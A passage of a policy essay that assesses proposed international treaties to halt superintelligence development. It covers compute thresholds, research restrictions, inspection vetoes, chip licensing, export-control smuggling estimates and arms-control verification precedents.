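The draft by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can test for that, which is also a weakness of the Sanders-Casar ban. The draft avoids much of this difficulty by presuming that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the agreement therefore relies on those limits, which are very low. The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's limit by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but not substantially retrain them.

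Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to account for future improvements in training methods. At the rate of improvement assumed above, a little over four years from now a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^26 FLOP today.

To stop the improvement itself, the draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted topic as monitored or forbidden. Countries would have to stop their citizens from doing, funding, teaching or publishing research on forbidden topics. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

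Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Many people who might accept a cap on giant data centres would reject the draft agreement because of its research restrictions. An American professor could break the law by publishing an algorithm, and the First Amendment might not allow such a law. The nearest precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a law is constitutional.

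Enforcement would require monitoring researchers. The draft suggests interviewing them, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Two governments could monitor that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the draft says that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a quite different approach to AI unnoticed. The restrictions would probably slow research a lot, since most researchers want to publish and keep their jobs, but could not guarantee that it stopped.

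Companies would also have to open their work to a rival state. Before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would report all its code and data to the treaty's technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block a modest project in the other. The draft limits what inspectors may take away and allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Those methods may be necessary to get armed forces to agree, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably do it in a military data centre.

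### The suspect's veto

If one country suspects another, the draft gives the accused five days to explain itself. An executive council may then order a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get into the site within 24 hours. But the council starts with only two members, the US and China, and can order an inspection only if both agree, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled this clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Any member can demand an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft could adopt that default, so that with a two-member council an inspection would go ahead unless both members opposed it. The harder problem is that either government might insist on keeping the veto.

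The rules on force are much looser than those on inspection. A country with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These must be proportionate and a last resort, and the country must publish its reasons, but it doesn't need the council's permission. On paper, the US would need China's consent to inspect a suspected Chinese data centre but not to attack it. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the country that took it might hold a veto.

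Such an attack might be a credible threat against a small state, but against a nuclear power it would risk a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people, over evidence that might be wrong. Between the US and China, the realistic penalty for resuming training is that the other country resumes too. As with the two firms in the earlier example, that threat works only if each can see what the other is doing.

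Withdrawal raises a similar problem. A departing country would have to remove or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. The country could still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to give up its chips first. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite United Nations sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions, in which each side could permanently switch off the other's chips, or both would keep important clusters in a third country. These would make it harder to leave, but also harder to persuade countries to join, and in the US a treaty already needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators vote.

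The draft acknowledges that no government is ready to sign it, that it would give up the American lead, and that it would forgo some of AI's benefits. It outlines a gradual route in which the two countries would begin with joint statements and an exchange of information, then notify each other of large training runs, and then test verification methods together before accepting any binding limit. The early stages require little of either country and would show whether each side lets the other check anything.

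### Putting the limit in the chip

Other proposals replace some of the inspectors with hardware. Ansari describes the Global Compute Pause Button, a plan by Ramiah and colleagues in which a registry would record every advanced chip and each chip would need a licence to run. Each chip would also count its own operations and stop at a fixed cap. Fewer foreign officials would have to read a company's code than under the draft treaty, and a chip would stop without anyone having to notice a violation first.

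But the draft could begin with the chips that exist today, whereas the Pause Button depends on meters that nobody has shown to work securely. The H100 already has operation counters, but its maker built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. A simple count also wouldn't show what the operations were for. At the speed assumed above, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, more than the draft's lower limit, whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Enforcing the cap would require distinguishing between these uses, which brings back the problem of checking what chips do.

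Whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's computers. Few governments would give Washington or Beijing that power. Some designs would require several governments to approve each licence, but Ansari found no detailed plan for choosing those governments or for handling cases where one does not reply.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a different approach, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. For perhaps 10 years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Inspectors could then check a chip's design at the factory and would have much less need to monitor how its owner used it.

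Chips already sold could still train models until they wore out or were collected, so governments would need to find them. Chips that only run models could also help with forbidden training. In reinforcement learning, they could presumably produce the model's attempts, which takes about a quarter of the operations. A ban on training-capable chips would therefore slow this kind of training without ending it.

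### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls are the nearest thing to a working system for restricting AI chips. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, and the government tightened the rules a year later. Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to check where a chip goes after the sale or what its buyer does with it.

In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, reported that the responsible bureau had only one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region through which smugglers send many chips. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Many buyers shared these chips, but a single organisation with 140,000 chips with the same speed as those in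 the breakout example could have performed 10^26 operations in three weeks. Across the full range of estimates, the breakout time varies from less than two weeks to more than nine months, which is too uncertain to base a treaty on.

Prosecutors have caught some of the smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or a year and a half of work towards the same total.

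The controls have still had an effect. Ansari cites an assessment that they were "mostly successful" in keeping the best chips from spreading, since smuggled chips are a small share of what Chinese companies would have bought openly. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and in one economic model Ansari describes, very strict controls can backfire for this reason.

A treaty would be easier to enforce than export controls in one respect, because China's government, which now has good reason to welcome smuggled chips, would have promised to help find them. But a government that broke its promise could hide chips far better than a smuggler can. American policy has also been inconsistent. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and then allowed them. In January 2026 it said it would consider sales of the much stronger H200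 case by case. Chinese negotiators might reasonably doubt that a limit on American companies would last longer than a limit on those companies' exports.

### Detecting a violation in time

The physicist Steven Koonin argues more generally that poor verification and national self-interest defeat agreements of this kind. The Biological Weapons Convention strongly supports his argument. It included no inspections when the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and the Soviet Union went on to run an enormous secret weapons programme.

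The argument from self-interest depends on what leaders believe. If they think superintelligence would give their country permanent dominance, they will cheat whenever they expect to succeed. If they think it would probably kill everyone, they have little to gain by building it first. Scher and colleagues rely on the second belief and concede that neither government holds it strongly enough yet. Leaders could also believe that other countries' superintelligence would be dangerous but their own would be safe, in which case they might sign a treaty and break it.

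The usual reply to doubts about verification comes from arms control. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for President Reagan, held that a treaty is verifiable if each side can detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other any benefit from it. By that standard, inspectors can miss a few hundred chips as long as they find tens of thousands in time. Negotiators can also restrict a treaty to what they can check. The 1963 test-ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, partly because the parties could not reliably detect them.

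The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test of this reply, because its inspectors have worked since 1997. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, although a requested inspection goes ahead by default. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and it may face a demand for an inspection of its own sites. If an AI treaty allowed 20 such inspections a year, countries might use none of them. The treaty could instead require a set number each year at sites drawn by lot from each side's list of suspected sites, so that an inspection no longer amounted to an accusation.

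Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries removed and destroyed. But Syria had kept some back. On 4 April 2017, its air force dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The US fired missiles at the air base three days later, relying on its own intelligence. International investigators did not formally blame the Syrian government until late October, and in November Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate.

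The national response took days, but the international finding on Syria took more than six months. A nuclear-armed violator would be much harder to punish on one country's word, so an AI treaty would need a joint finding that other governments believed. If that finding took as long as the one on Syria, it would come about 12 weeks before 10,000 hidden chips finished the run in the breakout example. If training methods improved threefold over the following year, it would come more than three months after the run finished.
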